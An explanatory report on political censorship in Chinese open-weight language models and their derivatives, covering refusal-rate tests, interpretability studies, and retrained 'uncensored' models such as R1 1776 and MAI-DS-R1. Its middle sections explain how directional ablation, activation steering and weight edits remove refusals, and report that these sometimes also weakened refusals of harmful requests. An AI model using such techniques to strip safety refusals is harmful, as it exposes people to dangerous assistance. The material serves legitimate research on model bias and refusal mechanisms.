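Researchers tested four Japanese models built on Qwen, along with 17 Chinese models and four versions of Llama. They asked each model 300 of the 2,100 official sample questions in Chinese and searched the answers for phrases such as "I cannot answer" or "as an AI language model". The Chinese models refused or hedged on 40.7% of the questions on average, the Japanese derivatives on 11.7% and the Llama models on 5.8%.

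The derivatives varied widely around their average. Two never refused or hedged, one did so on 11% of the questions and the last on 35.7%. Asked about supporting separatism in Taiwan, one derivative cited the constitution of the People's Republic of China and called the island an inseparable part of the country. Another described the Uyghur independence movement as illegal, violent and destructive. Additional training in Japan had clearly not removed the official Chinese line from these two models.

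These answers are more informative than the percentages. Some of the official questions are requests for help spreading false information or manipulating people, which a cautious model from any country might decline. One of the Llama models refused 21.3% of them. Searching for set phrases would also miss an answer that follows the official line without apologising. Ito and Takaguchi also read individual answers, which confirmed that two of the derivatives had lost much of their political character. But they asked everything in Chinese, and most users of these models presumably write in Japanese.

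The three companies behind the four models had all continued the training on Japanese text, so Ito and Takaguchi could not say why the results differed so much. One possible reason is that the models did not all start from the same form of Qwen. Alibaba publishes many Qwen models both before and after the post-training that turns them into assistants, and the list of 19 includes derivatives of both. A company that starts from the earlier form avoids most of Alibaba's post-training, but still inherits whatever the model learned from the text it was trained on. Ito and Takaguchi withheld the names of the four models, so nobody else can check whether this explains the difference.

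Other reports on derived models also disagree. Willison (2024) writes that Lin tried some of the Dolphin models, which independent developers had made by retraining Qwen 2, and found little or no Chinese political censorship left in them. *Guided Intelligence* covers models from ten companies, including both Chinese originals and models built on top of them, and finds none completely free of official guidance.

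The findings disagree partly because the tests measured different things. Lin's questions had been chosen because Qwen 2 refused them, and a retrained model could pass by answering. *Guided Intelligence* also tested for slanted answers on religion, culture and China's reputation abroad, which a model can give without refusing. Removing refusals is evidently easier than removing the slant, some of which probably comes from the training text.

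Users may not know to look for either. According to *Guided Intelligence*, the licences of Chinese open models do not require a company to disclose which model it built on. Ito and Takaguchi found that some of the Japanese derivatives were registered as "domestic base models" in projects organised by Japan's industry ministry and its technology development agency. A ministry or company that chooses one of these because it is Japanese could get answers that Alibaba trained into the original model to suit Chinese regulators.

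## Where censorship sits in the network and how it can be edited out

Since censored models usually still contain the facts, several research groups have tried to remove the censorship without retraining. They look for the pattern of internal activity that accompanies political censorship, then remove or counteract it while the model runs. These edits can eliminate most refusals. Few of the studies checked whether accurate answers replace the refusals, so that is much less certain.

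### Directions and ablation

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it represents every token as a list of numbers called an activation, which has 4,096 numbers in Qwen3-8B. A concept can correspond to a pattern across many of these numbers. Researchers call such a pattern a direction because they treat each activation as a point in a space with one dimension per number.

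To estimate a political direction, researchers give the model a set of sensitive prompts and a set of matched controls. The control for a question about Tiananmen might be a question about Kent State. The researchers record the activation of each prompt's last token at a chosen layer, just before the model starts its answer. They then subtract the average activation for the controls from the average for the sensitive prompts and rescale the result to a length of 1.

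For example, if a network's activations had only two numbers and averaged (4, 5) on the sensitive prompts and (1, 1) on the controls, the difference would be (3, 4). Its length is 5, so dividing by 5 gives the direction v = (0.6, 0.8).

Directional ablation removes the part of an activation that lies along this direction:

h' = h − α(h·v)v

Here h is the original activation, h' is the altered one and α is the strength of the edit. The product h·v measures how far the activation extends along v. For h = (3, 1) and v = (0.6, 0.8), it is 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6. With α = 1, the edit subtracts 2.6 times v, which is (1.56, 2.08), and leaves (1.44, −1.08). The result has no component along v, since 1.44 × 0.6 − 1.08 × 0.8 = 0. The edit does not change the part of h at right angles to v.

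At any other strength α, the remaining component is (1 − α) times the original. Frank tried strengths of 2, 5, 8, 12 and 20 on Qwen3-8B, all of which reverse the political component instead of removing it. In the example, a strength of 2 turns 2.6 into −2.6, and a strength of 20 turns it into −49.4, which makes the altered activation more than 15 times as long as the original. The distortion is probably less extreme in a real network, because the political component is a smaller part of the activation.

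At a strength of 2, which fully reverses the component along the direction, most of Qwen3-8B's refusals persisted. They disappeared at 8, and at 20 the text became less coherent. These results suggest that the direction does not control refusal by itself. If it did, removing the component should have been enough to stop the refusals. Later layers may rebuild the signal from other parts of the activation, so that only a strong intervention overrides it.

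Frank's edit is therefore close to activation steering, in which researchers add or subtract a direction to change a model's behaviour. The main difference is that simple steering moves every activation by the same amount, while Frank's formula moves an activation further the more of the political direction it contains, and leaves it unchanged if it contains none.

A component of zero isn't necessarily neutral either. In the example, the average control prompt has a component of 1.4 along v, so complete ablation leaves a sensitive prompt with less of the political direction than an ordinary one. Cyberey and Evans deal with this by measuring from a reference point, the average activation on prompts where it is unclear whether the model will refuse. If that average had a component of 2, they would subtract only 0.6 of the 2.6. They then add a chosen multiple of the direction, which can strengthen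 or weaken the censorship.

### Why a perfect score means nothing

An edit can target political content only if the model's activations distinguish it from other content. Researchers often test this with a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations. Frank trained probes to tell 24 sensitive prompts from 24 matched controls. The probes were 100% accurate on all nine open-weight models, at every layer Frank examined.

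The same kind of probe separated food from technology and geography from music with 100% accuracy in Qwen3-8B. Frank then shuffled the political labels at random, so that they no longer matched the content, and the probes still scored 100% at every layer from the third onwards.

Frank's perfect score was practically guaranteed in advance, for a geometric reason. A straight line can divide three points on a sheet of paper into any two groups, provided the points aren't in a row. With four points this sometimes fails. For example, no straight line separates one pair of opposite corners of a square from the other pair. Each extra dimension allows one more point, so a probe in 4,096 dimensions can divide 48 prompts into any two groups.

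A better test withholds a whole subject from training. Frank trained each probe on five subjects, such as Tibet, Xinjiang and Hong Kong, then tested it on a sixth, such as Tiananmen. A probe that had only memorised its training prompts would do no better than chance on the sixth. At the best layer, average accuracy across the withheld subjects ranged from 93.8% to 100% in eight models. In a similar test with shuffled labels, accuracy fell to chance, about 50%. The activations evidently contain something that the sensitive subjects share.

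These figures are slightly inflated because Frank chose the best layer after seeing the results. This made little difference for most of the models, but GLM-4 averaged 78.8% across its middle and later layers, compared with 94.8% at its best layer, and Microsoft's Phi-4-mini averaged 83.3%, compared with 99%. Another limitation is that some withheld subjects had only two prompts.

It is less clear what the shared signal represents. Frank's controls were about subjects unconnected with the Chinese Communist Party. If they were also unconnected with China, a probe could pass the test by recognising any question about China, sensitive or not. Harmless questions about China would be a stricter control. A later paper, *How Alignment Routes* (Frank, 2026), reports that the same keyword gets different scores in Qwen3-8B depending on how the question is framed, so the signal is probably more than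 a list of Chinese names.

### From recognising a subject to answering

The activations of Microsoft's Phi-4-mini separated the political prompts as well as those of most Chinese models did, though Chinese regulators have no say in its training. A model can therefore recognise a subject without censoring it. In Frank's account, a model first detects the subject, then routes it to a type of response, and finally writes the answer. Frank holds that nearly every model can detect the subject and that post-training teaches the routing, so one company's model learns to answer questions about Tiananmen with the official line while another's learns to give the facts.

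Yi-1.5-9B, from the Chinese company 01.AI, fits this well. Probes detected political content in its activations, but the model refused no political prompts in English and only about 6% in Chinese. Yu's early test had also found an uncensored Yi model on Hugging Face. Frank concludes that post-training never linked the political subjects Yi detects to a censored response. The evidence has gaps, however. Frank reports how often Yi refused but not whether it gave the official line instead, and left Yi out of the main results because of problems with the data.

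Frank presents the three stages as a description that fits the results, not as an observed mechanism. *How Alignment Routes* looks for the mechanism, concentrating on attention heads, which are small units within each layer that move information between tokens. Qwen3-8B has 1,152 of them.

To test a head, Frank ran a sensitive prompt and a matched control, then swapped the head's activations between them. The head had been contributing to the censorship if the swap moved the sensitive prompt towards an ordinary answer, and it could help to start the censorship if the swap moved the control away from one. Across 120 pairs of prompts, one head in layer 17 showed both effects most clearly. It comes just after the layers where the political signal forms, and it draws mainly on the sensitive word in sensitive prompts but on punctuation in controls.

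Several heads in layers 22 and 23 then strengthen the signal. When Frank switched off the layer-17 head, five of the six later heads contributed less. This supports the idea that routing happens after detection and in a particular order.

The effects are small, though. Swapping the layer-17 head closed only about 1.1% of the gap between the sensitive and ordinary prompts in one direction and 0.3% in the other. The effect is too consistent to be noise, but too small for this head to control the censorship on its own. Frank also ran the swaps on only ten of the 1,152 heads, chosen by earlier screening, so a more important one could be among the rest. The parts of each layer that work on one token at a time also contribute.

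Phi-4-mini and Google's Gemma-2-2B have a similar chain of attention heads at different positions, so Chinese post-training probably uses a general way that models learn to refuse. In Phi, switching off the head at the start of the chain didn't prevent any of 30 refusals, so knowing where the routing begins is not yet enough to edit it.

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compares two models' activations and picks out features that differ, without anyone specifying in advance what to look for. One such feature, in both a DeepSeek-R1 model and Qwen3, corresponds to alignment with the Chinese government. The researchers strengthened and weakened it while the models answered 30 neutral questions on subjects such as Xinjiang and press freedom. Because the feature was found without specifying a target, it is useful support for Frank's directions, which depend heavily on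 the choice of prompts.

### What models answered after ablation

Frank also had people read what the models wrote after ablation, which few other studies have done. Frank reports the results for a panel of models and separately for Qwen3-8B.

| Models | Condition | Answers | Accurate | Partly factual | Evasive | Wrong event |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel | Before ablation | 32 | 47% | 16% | 19% | 0% |
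| Panel | After ablation | 32 | 53% | 22% | 13% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B | After ablation | 96 | 1% | 0% | 1% | 39% |

Frank concludes that most models simply answer the question once the censorship is removed. The panel is weak evidence for this. Accurate answers rose from 15 to 17 and evasive ones fell from six to four, changes that could easily be due to chance. There was also little room for improvement, because nearly half of the answers were accurate before editing. The panel does show that ablation needn't damage a model's factual knowledge. No answer described the wrong event, and invented or incoherent answers fell slightly, from five to four.

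Qwen3-8B's answers were far worse. It described Pearl Harbor when asked about Tiananmen, and Waterloo when asked about the Hundred Flowers campaign, Mao's brief invitation to criticise the Party. Besides the answers that described the wrong event, 20% gave the wrong date, 14% were entirely off topic and 19% were garbled. Frank writes that 72% of the answers had a wrong event or date, but the detailed figures give 59%. The higher number seems to include the off-topic answers.

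Frank's explanation is that Qwen3-8B stores facts about Tiananmen and the signal to censor them along the same direction, so ablation removes both. The way Frank estimated the direction may also have contributed. Subtracting the controls keeps every consistent difference between the two sets of prompts. If the sensitive prompts were about China and the controls were about events elsewhere, the direction would represent "Chinese history" as well as "sensitive". Strongly reversing it would then push the activation past the controls and away from China, making answers like Pearl Harbor and Waterloo unsurprising.

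Intervention strength matters here too, because the Qwen3-8B answers come from across Frank's sweep, which included strengths high enough to make the text less coherent. Concluding that Alibaba's model is organised differently from the others would be premature without comparing them at strengths that distort their activations equally. Repeating the test with harmless Chinese topics as controls would show how much of the damage comes from the prompts.

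The refusal results have a similar weakness. According to Frank, ablating the political direction eliminated refusals in all five models tested. But before ablation, DeepSeek's distilled 7B model had refused only two of 48 prompts, Phi-4-mini had refused three, and GLM-4 had refused five. Only Qwen3-8B, which had refused 17 of 72 prompts, provided a substantial test.

As a check, Frank ablated directions unrelated to politics, including sentiment, formality and a random one. In Qwen3-8B, this never changed the refusal rate by more than 2.8 percentage points, or two answers. That is reassuring, but the random direction is an easier test than it seems, because ablating it hardly disturbs the model. Ablation subtracts a multiple of the activation's existing component along a direction, and in 4,096 dimensions a random direction typically captures only about one sixty-fourth of the activation's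 length. A fairer comparison would push the activation along a random direction as far as ablating the political direction moves it.

The result also depended on the subjects used to estimate the direction. A direction that Frank estimated from Tiananmen prompts cut Qwen3-8B's refusals on Tiananmen from about 100% to zero. Frank had also used half of the test prompts to choose the strength, but refusals disappeared again in a retest with separate prompts. A direction estimated from eight subjects reduced refusals across a broad set of prompts only from 23.6% to about 18%.

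This is evidence against a single switch for all political censorship. The model may have partly separate directions for Tiananmen, Taiwan and Xinjiang, and averaging them could produce a direction that matches none of them well. Someone who edits the model and tests it only on the subject used to find the direction could then miss most of the remaining censorship.

### Whether political and safety refusals are separate

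Someone who wants a model to discuss Tiananmen probably still wants it to refuse to help build a bomb. Removing only the political refusals is easier if the model handles the two kinds of refusal separately. Frank therefore compared the political direction with a safety direction estimated from harmful and harmless prompts.

The measure was the cosine, which for two directions of length 1 is their dot product, calculated the same way as h·v. The cosine is 1 when the directions are identical and 0 when they are at right angles. For example, (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6) have a cosine of 0, so ablating one leaves any component along the other unchanged.

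In four of the five models, from Alibaba, DeepSeek, Microsoft and 01.AI, the cosine was close to zero at nearly every depth. It never rose above 0.07, though it reached −0.14 in the earliest layers of Yi, 01.AI's model. The exception was Zhipu's GLM-4, where the cosine was 0.93 in layers 4 to 6 and 0.51 in layers 15 to 18, before falling to about zero near the end. This might mean GLM-4 uses much of the same machinery to recognise dangerous requests and politically sensitive ones.

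But the high figure depended on the prompts. When Frank estimated GLM's political direction from a broader set, the cosine in layer 6 fell to 0.16 (plausible range −0.16 to 0.30). GLM's political direction was also unstable across random samples of the same prompts. The resampled directions had a cosine of only 0.55 to 0.80 with the original, whereas in Qwen3-8B the cosine stayed above 0.95 from layer 12 onwards.

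Frank's own corrections show how misleading small samples can be. When the number of safety prompt pairs increased from eight to 120, Yi's cosine fell from 0.83 to 0.06, while GLM's rose from −0.11 to 0.93. Frank now recommends at least 60 to 90 pairs for such comparisons, but the political directions still come from only 24 pairs.

A cosine near zero is weak evidence that two behaviours are independent, because two unrelated directions in thousands of dimensions are almost always nearly at right angles, and later layers can still combine them. Ablating the safety direction in Qwen3-8B left the model refusing 35% of the political prompts, evading another 23% and answering none accurately. These results don't support Frank's suggestion that the model combines the directions in some such way, so that the ablation removes political censorship too.

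Frank also tried to transfer a direction between different companies' models. Qwen3-8B's political direction had a cosine of 0.004 with GLM-4's and barely changed GLM-4's refusals, which went from five in 48 to four. Frank takes this as evidence that each company builds its own routing. But nothing makes two separately trained networks use the same coordinates, so their directions probably wouldn't match even if both handled politics the same way. Anyone editing a model therefore has to estimate its direction separately.

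### Steering instead of ablating

DeepSeek's distilled R1 models often respond to political questions by skipping their reasoning. Cyberey and Evans looked for a direction behind this behavior using a procedure similar to the one they had used for ordinary refusals. There, they had weighted each prompt's activation by the estimated likelihood that the model would decline it, so prompts it almost always declined counted for more than borderline ones. The similar procedure for skipped reasoning produced what they call a "thought suppression" vector. When they subtracted multiples of this vector, the models reasoned and censored less.

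Naseh and colleagues had achieved a similar result with the full R1 by writing the first few words of its reasoning. Their method is simpler for anyone who only wants an answer from R1, because it doesn't require access to the activations. The vector reveals more about the network, because it shows that the habit corresponds to a direction in the activations that researchers can measure and adjust by degrees.

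Neither approach helps much with models that reason normally and then give the official line. García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus (2025), in *Refusal Steering*, found that for this reason, looking for stock refusal phrases didn't work on recent Qwen models. They sampled five answers to each prompt and had a language model judge them, counting official-line answers, changes of subject and omissions as refusals. Their "refusal rate" is therefore a rate of censored answers, and is much broader than Frank's.

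García-Ferrero and colleagues also changed how they calculate the direction. Subtracting one group's average from the other's gives weight to any number that differs between the groups, even if it varies widely among ordinary answers. Their method gives such numbers less weight. Suppose the difference is (2, 2), but the first number has a variance of 9 across ordinary answers and the second a variance of 1. Dividing by the variances gives roughly (0.2, 2), so the new direction relies almost entirely on the second number, where the difference is more informative. The full method also accounts for how the numbers vary together.

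Some of their controls suited the task better than Frank's. One set of training prompts paired 579 sensitive questions with 562 general questions about China, so the resulting direction should have much less to do with China in general. A larger set added mathematics, code and everyday conversation.

For Alibaba's 80-billion-parameter Qwen3-Next, the best version applied a small push at 16 layers. The researchers' search could also remove the existing component before adding the push, as Cyberey and Evans do, but for this model it always left the component in place. The researchers then tested the steered models on 340 sensitive prompts about China and 100 harmful requests.

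| Model | Censored answers before | Censored answers after | Harmful requests refused before | Harmful requests refused after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next, 80 billion parameters | 92% | 24% | 99% | 99% |
| Reasoning model, 4 billion parameters | 81% | 35% | 98% | 78% |
| Standard model, 4 billion parameters | 89% | 33% | 99% | 55% |

For the largest model, censored answers fell from 314 to 81. García-Ferrero and colleagues don't aim for zero, because some of the prompts involve incitement to insurrection or acts that carry severe legal penalties. They consider a rate of 30% to 40% reasonable, so by that standard the steered model answered slightly too often.

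That version was the best of eight combinations of method and training prompts. The other seven left between 27% and 67% of answers censored, and all of them lowered the model's refusal rate for harmful requests, to between 81% and 92%. The best version would probably do somewhat worse on a new test, because it was chosen for its results on this one. Many of the training prompts also came from the same collection as the test prompts, so the method might do less well on questions from another source.

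The smaller models are the clearest evidence that political and safety refusals can be hard to separate. The researchers suggest that a large model has room to represent them separately, while a small one uses similar activations for both. This is plausible, but the study has only one large model, and its architecture differs from that of the small ones. The study does show that anyone who edits out political censorship needs to test the model's other refusals afterwards, regardless of the cosine similarity between the political and safety directions.

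Steering reduced the large model's performance as well. Its score on a set of hard engineering questions fell from 76.9% to 67.7%. Scores in school mathematics, programming and following instructions hardly changed, so the loss would be easy to miss with a narrower set of tests.

García-Ferrero and colleagues found that activations predicted refusals best in a late layer, the 42nd. Frank had found that ablation worked best at 40% to 65% of a model's depth. These findings are compatible because the model has largely settled on its response by the late layers, so the outcome is easiest to read there, but an edit has more influence earlier. The models also differ greatly in size.

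García-Ferrero and colleagues also argue that refusal doesn't depend on a single direction, because the ten largest numbers in their steering vector account for only 1.9% of its total magnitude. This doesn't follow, because a single direction can be spread over thousands of numbers, just as (0.6, 0.8) is one direction described by two numbers. To show that refusal needs more than one direction, they would have to remove one completely and find that others still produced refusals. Frank's weak results with the eight-subject direction are better evidence that political censorship doesn't depend on a single direction.

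The same vector can add censorship. Applying it in the opposite direction raised the model's refusal rate on world politics, including questions about the European Commission and Britain's health service, from 25% to nearly 50%, with little effect on other prompts. The rate could reach 72% before the model became much less useful in general. A company or government outside China could use the technique to make an open-weight model avoid subjects it considers sensitive.

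García-Ferrero and colleagues did not measure whether the steered models' new answers were true. Steering adds no information to a model, so its answers are limited by what it learned in training. But they found that Qwen3 still contained a good deal of information about the sensitive subjects, including opposing views, which is consistent with Casademunt and colleagues' success in recovering facts from it.

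### Edited models for download

Activation steering requires software that alters the activations whenever the model runs. Companies can also edit the weights, so that anyone who downloads the model gets the new behaviour without extra software. Multiverse Computing, where García-Ferrero and colleagues work, has published several such models.

Multiverse Computing's *Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking-Uncensored Release* (2025) announced an edited version of the model from the company's study, with no new parameters or training data. Multiverse promised "Identical behavior on non-censored prompts", but the steered version in the study had lost nine percentage points on engineering questions, so the claim needs testing on the released weights. Multiverse also published its code and data for measuring censorship and safety, which makes such a test easier.

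In July 2026 the company did the same for newer models from Zhipu and Alibaba. According to Multiverse Computing's *GLM 5.1 and Qwen 3.6 27B, Now Uncensored* (2026), its team identified and removed the specific weights responsible for the restrictions, while keeping refusals of harmful requests. Frank's and García-Ferrero's results suggest that the censorship involves several heads and many layers, rather than the small, separate part of the network that "specific weights" implies. Editing selected weights may still work, because the edit only has to interrupt the process somewhere, but its success wouldn't show that those weights contained the censorship.

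Interpretic AI released an edited version of Qwen3.8-27B on 31 October 2026. The AI grader had judged 98 of the original model's 113 answers to Pan and Xu's sensitive questions to be censored. After the edit, that number fell to four, or 3.5%, according to *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models*.

A change that large can't be due to chance, and Chinese is the harder language for most of these models. But Interpretic describes its method only as a "targeted weight edit" and has published neither a paper nor code, so nobody else can tell whether it removed a direction, as Frank tried to do, or changed the weights in some other way. The political questions were only in Chinese, so the edit's effect in English is unknown.

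Interpretic cautions that a substantive answer can still be wrong. When asked about Tiananmen, Qwen3-8B no longer refused or repeated the official line, but it described Pearl Harbor instead. A grader checking only for censorship might have passed that answer.

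## Removing censorship by retraining: R1 1776 and its successors

Retraining shows a model new answers, whereas editing its network leaves it with the knowledge it already had. Somebody therefore has to decide what the new answers should contain. The best-known retrained model is R1 1776, which the American AI search company Perplexity released on 18 February 2025, about a month after R1 appeared. The number in its name is the year of the American Declaration of Independence.

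### How Perplexity made R1 1776

TestingCatalog's *Perplexity AI unlocks R1 1776 for developers with open source release* reproduces the announcement, in which Perplexity promised "uncensored, unbiased, and factual information". The model card, Perplexity's *R1 1776*, states the purpose more bluntly as removing Chinese Communist Party censorship. Perplexity also had a business reason, since people who ask a search engine about Taiwan need factual answers rather than slogans. It sold a search model called Sonar Reasoning that ran on R1, according to OpenRouter's *R1 1776* (2025), a page on a service that gives programmers access to many companies' models.

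Human experts first identified about 300 topics that the Party censors. Perplexity used their list to build a classifier to recognise questions on those topics in several languages. It then ran the classifier on its own users' questions and kept those flagged with high confidence. Neowin's *Perplexity releases open-source R1 1776 reasoning model without China censorship* quotes the company as saying that it used only questions from users who had explicitly agreed to this, and discarded any that contained personal information. About 40,000 prompts remained.

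According to *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, the classifier picked the 40,000 prompts for their sensitive subjects, not for how R1 had replied, so R1 may have answered some of them without censorship. The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1* instead describes them as prompts that had already drawn censored replies.

Each prompt then needed a factual answer and a trace of written reasoning in R1's style. Perplexity reported that finding these was among its biggest challenges. The traces mattered because training R1 on answers alone could have taught it to stop reasoning. In the Taiwan experiment by Naseh and colleagues, a few dozen examples with empty reasoning were enough to make a model skip its reasoning on science questions too.

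R1 usually wrote no reasoning traces on these questions, though it would otherwise have been the obvious source for them. OpenAI's reasoning models didn't show their full reasoning to outsiders. Writing 40,000 traces by hand in many languages would have been slow and expensive, and few people write out their reasoning the way R1 does. The trace also has to lead to the answer. If it goes back and forth about whether the subject is allowed and a frank answer follows anyway, the model may learn that its reasoning has no bearing on its answer.

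The Decoder notes that Perplexity did not disclose where its answers and traces came from. The company trained the model with NeMo 2.0, Nvidia's software for training large models across many chips, according to *R1 1776* (2025), from the tool directory There's AI For That. Before any training starts, R1's 671 billion parameters take up about 1.3 terabytes at two bytes each, more than twice the memory of a standard server with eight 80-gigabyte chips.

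Perplexity tested R1 1776 on more than 1,000 sensitive examples in several languages. Human annotators and AI judges estimated how likely the model was to evade a question or give an overly sanitised reply. The company also ran mathematics and reasoning benchmarks. R1 1776 did about as well as R1 on these, and Perplexity concluded that removing the censorship had "no impact on its core reasoning capabilities". Neither test measured whether the new political answers were true.

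The weights are on Hugging Face under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the model, but the training data was not released with them. Soon after the release, a Hugging Face user called Jefeng asked about the data in a post titled *Are you considering open-sourcing the training data?* and had no reply a day later. Without the data, outsiders can't see which account of Xinjiang or Taiwan the model learned to give, or trace its mistakes to specific training examples.

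### More willing, but perhaps less accurate

Naseh and colleagues put all 10,030 of their English questions to R1 1776 through Perplexity's API, and it censored none of them. It never gave a stock paragraph, refused flatly, or reasoned at length and then declined. For English questions like these, the true rate of censored replies is probably below 0.03%.

They compared R1 1776 with the original R1, using their changed prompt to make the original reason before answering. The original still gave 215 censored replies, so R1 1776 did slightly better on willingness to answer.

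The comparison of accuracy gave the opposite result. The researchers took 600 of the questions, 200 each from Reddit, Twitter and GPT-4o, and asked two OpenAI models which of the two answers to each was more factually accurate.

| Question put to the judge | Judge | Preferred R1, led to reason first | Preferred R1 1776 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which answer is more accurate? | GPT-4.1 | 58.2% | 41.8% |
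| Which answer is more accurate? | o3 | 62.5% | 37.5% |
| Which answer is closer to that of o3-mini-high? | GPT-4.1 | 69.8% | 30.2% |

One question was about Qin Yongmin, a veteran Chinese dissident. R1 1776 described him as a student leader in the 1989 Tiananmen protests and a co-author of Charter 08, a manifesto for democracy. Both claims are false. R1 correctly traced the start of his activism to the Democracy Wall movement of the late 1970s, and described him only as a signatory of Charter 08.

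The retraining may have caused these mistakes. The model linked a less famous dissident to the two most famous events in the history of Chinese dissent, which Perplexity's training examples presumably mentioned often. If those examples also contained facts that R1 had never learned, they could have taught the model to state details confidently whether or not it had learned them. But this is a guess from one example, and the original R1 also makes things up.

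The preference for R1 is too large to be chance, because two equally accurate models would almost never split 58% to 42% over 600 pairs. It is much less clear what the preference means. The judges had to choose a winner each time, so the percentages don't show how many errors either model made, or whether most of the differences were trivial. Two thirds of the questions came from social media, where people often ask questions about China that have no single factual answer. Naseh and colleagues report no human check of the verdicts. They also don't mention swapping the order of the two answers, a standard precaution because AI judges often favour the answer in one position.

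The last row of the table adds little. Naseh and colleagues treat o3-mini-high as relatively unbiased on China, but it comes from the same company as both judges, so it isn't a neutral standard. An answer can also resemble o3-mini-high's in style or emphasis without being more accurate. Tendencies the judges share could have influenced all three rows.

The comparison is modest evidence against the claim that retraining made R1's answers more accurate than those R1 could already give. It doesn't show that R1 1776 is worse than R1 as most people use it. When asked directly about Taiwan, R1 gives a stock paragraph, while R1 1776 at least tries to answer.

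### Microsoft used R1 to correct R1

Microsoft released its own retrained R1, called MAI-DS-R1, two months later, in April 2025 (Microsoft, 2025). Microsoft trained it on about 350,000 examples in many languages, covering subjects on which people had reported bias, and on another 110,000 from a public collection called Tulu 3 to teach it to decline harmful requests.

According to Microsoft's Azure catalogue entry for *MAI-DS-R1*, R1 itself wrote the reasoning and final answers for both sets. Since R1 usually skips its reasoning on sensitive questions, Microsoft presumably got it to reason first, or generated many replies and discarded the censored ones.

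Having R1 write the training answers is a neat way around the shortage of reasoning traces, and it fits the other evidence that censored models still hold most of the facts. In its model card, *MAI-DS-R1*, Microsoft describes the purpose partly as filling "information gaps", but R1's answers can't contain much that R1 didn't know, unless Microsoft also gave it documents to work from. Any slant that remains when R1 reasons would also end up in the training examples. Microsoft warns in the card that the model may retain biases from the original.

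Microsoft tested MAI-DS-R1 on 3,300 prompts in 11 languages, covering subjects that R1 blocked. The model card lists 99.3% of them as "blocked", evidently a slip for "unblocked", which would leave about 23 unanswered. R1 1776 had the same rate. MAI-DS-R1 scored higher than R1 1776 on Microsoft's satisfaction scale, which rates from 0 to 4 whether a reply addresses the question. A relevant but false reply could presumably score well.

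Microsoft also ran 320 requests from HarmBench, a public test of whether models will help with things like cybercrime or chemical weapons. MAI-DS-R1 produced less harmful material than either R1 or R1 1776, which suggests that a developer can remove political refusals and strengthen safety refusals in the same round of training. The model card's summary compares R1 and R1 1776 only with Microsoft's model, not with each other, so it doesn't establish that Perplexity's training made R1 more dangerous.

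Microsoft reported in its model card for MAI-DS-R1 that R1 1776 did significantly worse than R1 on a set of school-level word problems in Chinese, while MAI-DS-R1 did about as well as R1. Perplexity had reported no loss in performance, but the two companies could both be right if Perplexity tested mathematics mostly in English. Microsoft was promoting a rival model, but its claim is easy to check because anyone can download both sets of weights and run the problems.

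It is unclear why political training would damage arithmetic in Chinese in particular. Perplexity's prompts were multilingual, and if the reasoning traces paired with the Chinese prompts were poor or in the wrong language, the model may have learned to reason badly when prompted in Chinese. R1 itself generated the text of Microsoft's examples, so training on them would have changed its reasoning less.

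### A smaller R1 from Multiverse

The full-size R1, retrained or not, is too big for most organisations to run. In November 2025 Multiverse Computing's *DeepSeek R1 Uncensored* (2025) introduced R1 Slim, which has 300 billion fewer parameters than the original, a cut of about 45%. Multiverse says that this halves the memory and running costs while maintaining accuracy on reasoning tasks, and that the company also removed R1's political censorship. Futurism's *AI Uncensored* more cautiously presents this as the company's claim.

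Compressing a model and removing its censorship at the same time makes it harder to tell which change caused an error. If R1 Slim gets the date of a protest wrong, the cause could be the loss of 300 billion parameters or the removal of censorship. A fair test would need a third model, compressed in the same way but still censored. Multiverse offered R1 Slim through its own API and Amazon's marketplace, so customers again relied on a company to run the model for them.

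### Retraining Qwen

By autumn 2026 most of this work had moved to Alibaba's models, which are smaller and far more widely used as a starting point. Hirundo, the company that tested Qwen3-Coder's code for different clients, used what it calls behavioural unlearning to remove that model's political alignment. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* describes this as extra training that makes a model forget one behaviour while keeping its other abilities.

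On CCPC-500, Hirundo's own test of 500 politically sensitive questions, the share of answers that contained censorship, bias or propaganda fell from 46.6% to 4.0%. Luria reports that the company had treated the general-purpose Qwen3.6-35B earlier in October and cut its share from 89.8% to 2.8%.

Neither drop could be due to chance. But Hirundo wrote the questions, chose what counts as propaganda, carried out the repair and sells it. On ten other programming tasks, the modified model built working apps about as often as the original, which is decent evidence against broad damage to its coding. That result doesn't show whether its new political answers are accurate or how the unlearning works. The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote, "I would like more details on how the bias was removed" (Schneier (2026), in *Bias in Qwen3-Coder Model*).

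Two weeks later, Nous Research's *Introducing Arete-27B* (2026) described a retrained Qwen3.8-27B. Unlike Perplexity, Nous Research published the training data and test questions along with the weights. It used only supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. The answers came from Inkling, an open-weight model from the American company Thinking Machines Lab.

The Korean article *Arete-27B* (2026) reports that the share of answers adopting the Chinese government's position fell from 22% to 0.9% on 803 prompts, or from about 177 answers to seven. The average score for factual accuracy rose from 2.32 to 2.98 out of 5, which is still mediocre. The model was therefore far from reliable even after it had dropped almost all of the official line.

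Nous used only English prompts for training and testing, and has published no results for Chinese, the language in which Qwen's censorship is more severe. Interpretic had tested the same Qwen3.8-27B in Chinese and counted 87% of its answers as censored, compared with 22% in Nous's English test. The questions and grading also differed, so language can't explain the whole gap.

Perplexity promised answers without bias, while Nous says openly that it trained Arete to "reinforce Western values" and argues that the leading companies' AI models are too alike in their outlook. Nous's description of retraining is probably the more honest one, because a model trained on Inkling's answers also learns what those answers emphasize and omit. Retraining is a clear improvement when it replaces the official line with facts, such as what happened in Beijing in June 1989. But whether a state should put stability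 before free speech is a matter of opinion, and there retraining has only replaced one developer's opinion with another's.

### Data, cost and damage

The amounts of data differ enormously.

| Model | Training data | Source of the new answers | Side effects on other work |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 1776 | About 40,000 prompts | Undisclosed | Worse at Chinese word problems in Microsoft's test |
| MAI-DS-R1 | About 350,000 examples, plus 110,000 on safety | R1 | General ability about the same; fewer harmful answers |
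| Arete-27B | About 26.4 million tokens, used twice | Inkling | Not covered by its political test |

Microsoft used almost nine times as many political examples as Perplexity and unblocked the same share of prompts, so past a certain point, more data doesn't seem to make R1 answer more prompts. The extra examples may have improved the answers or reduced the damage to the model, but Microsoft changed too many things at once to tell.

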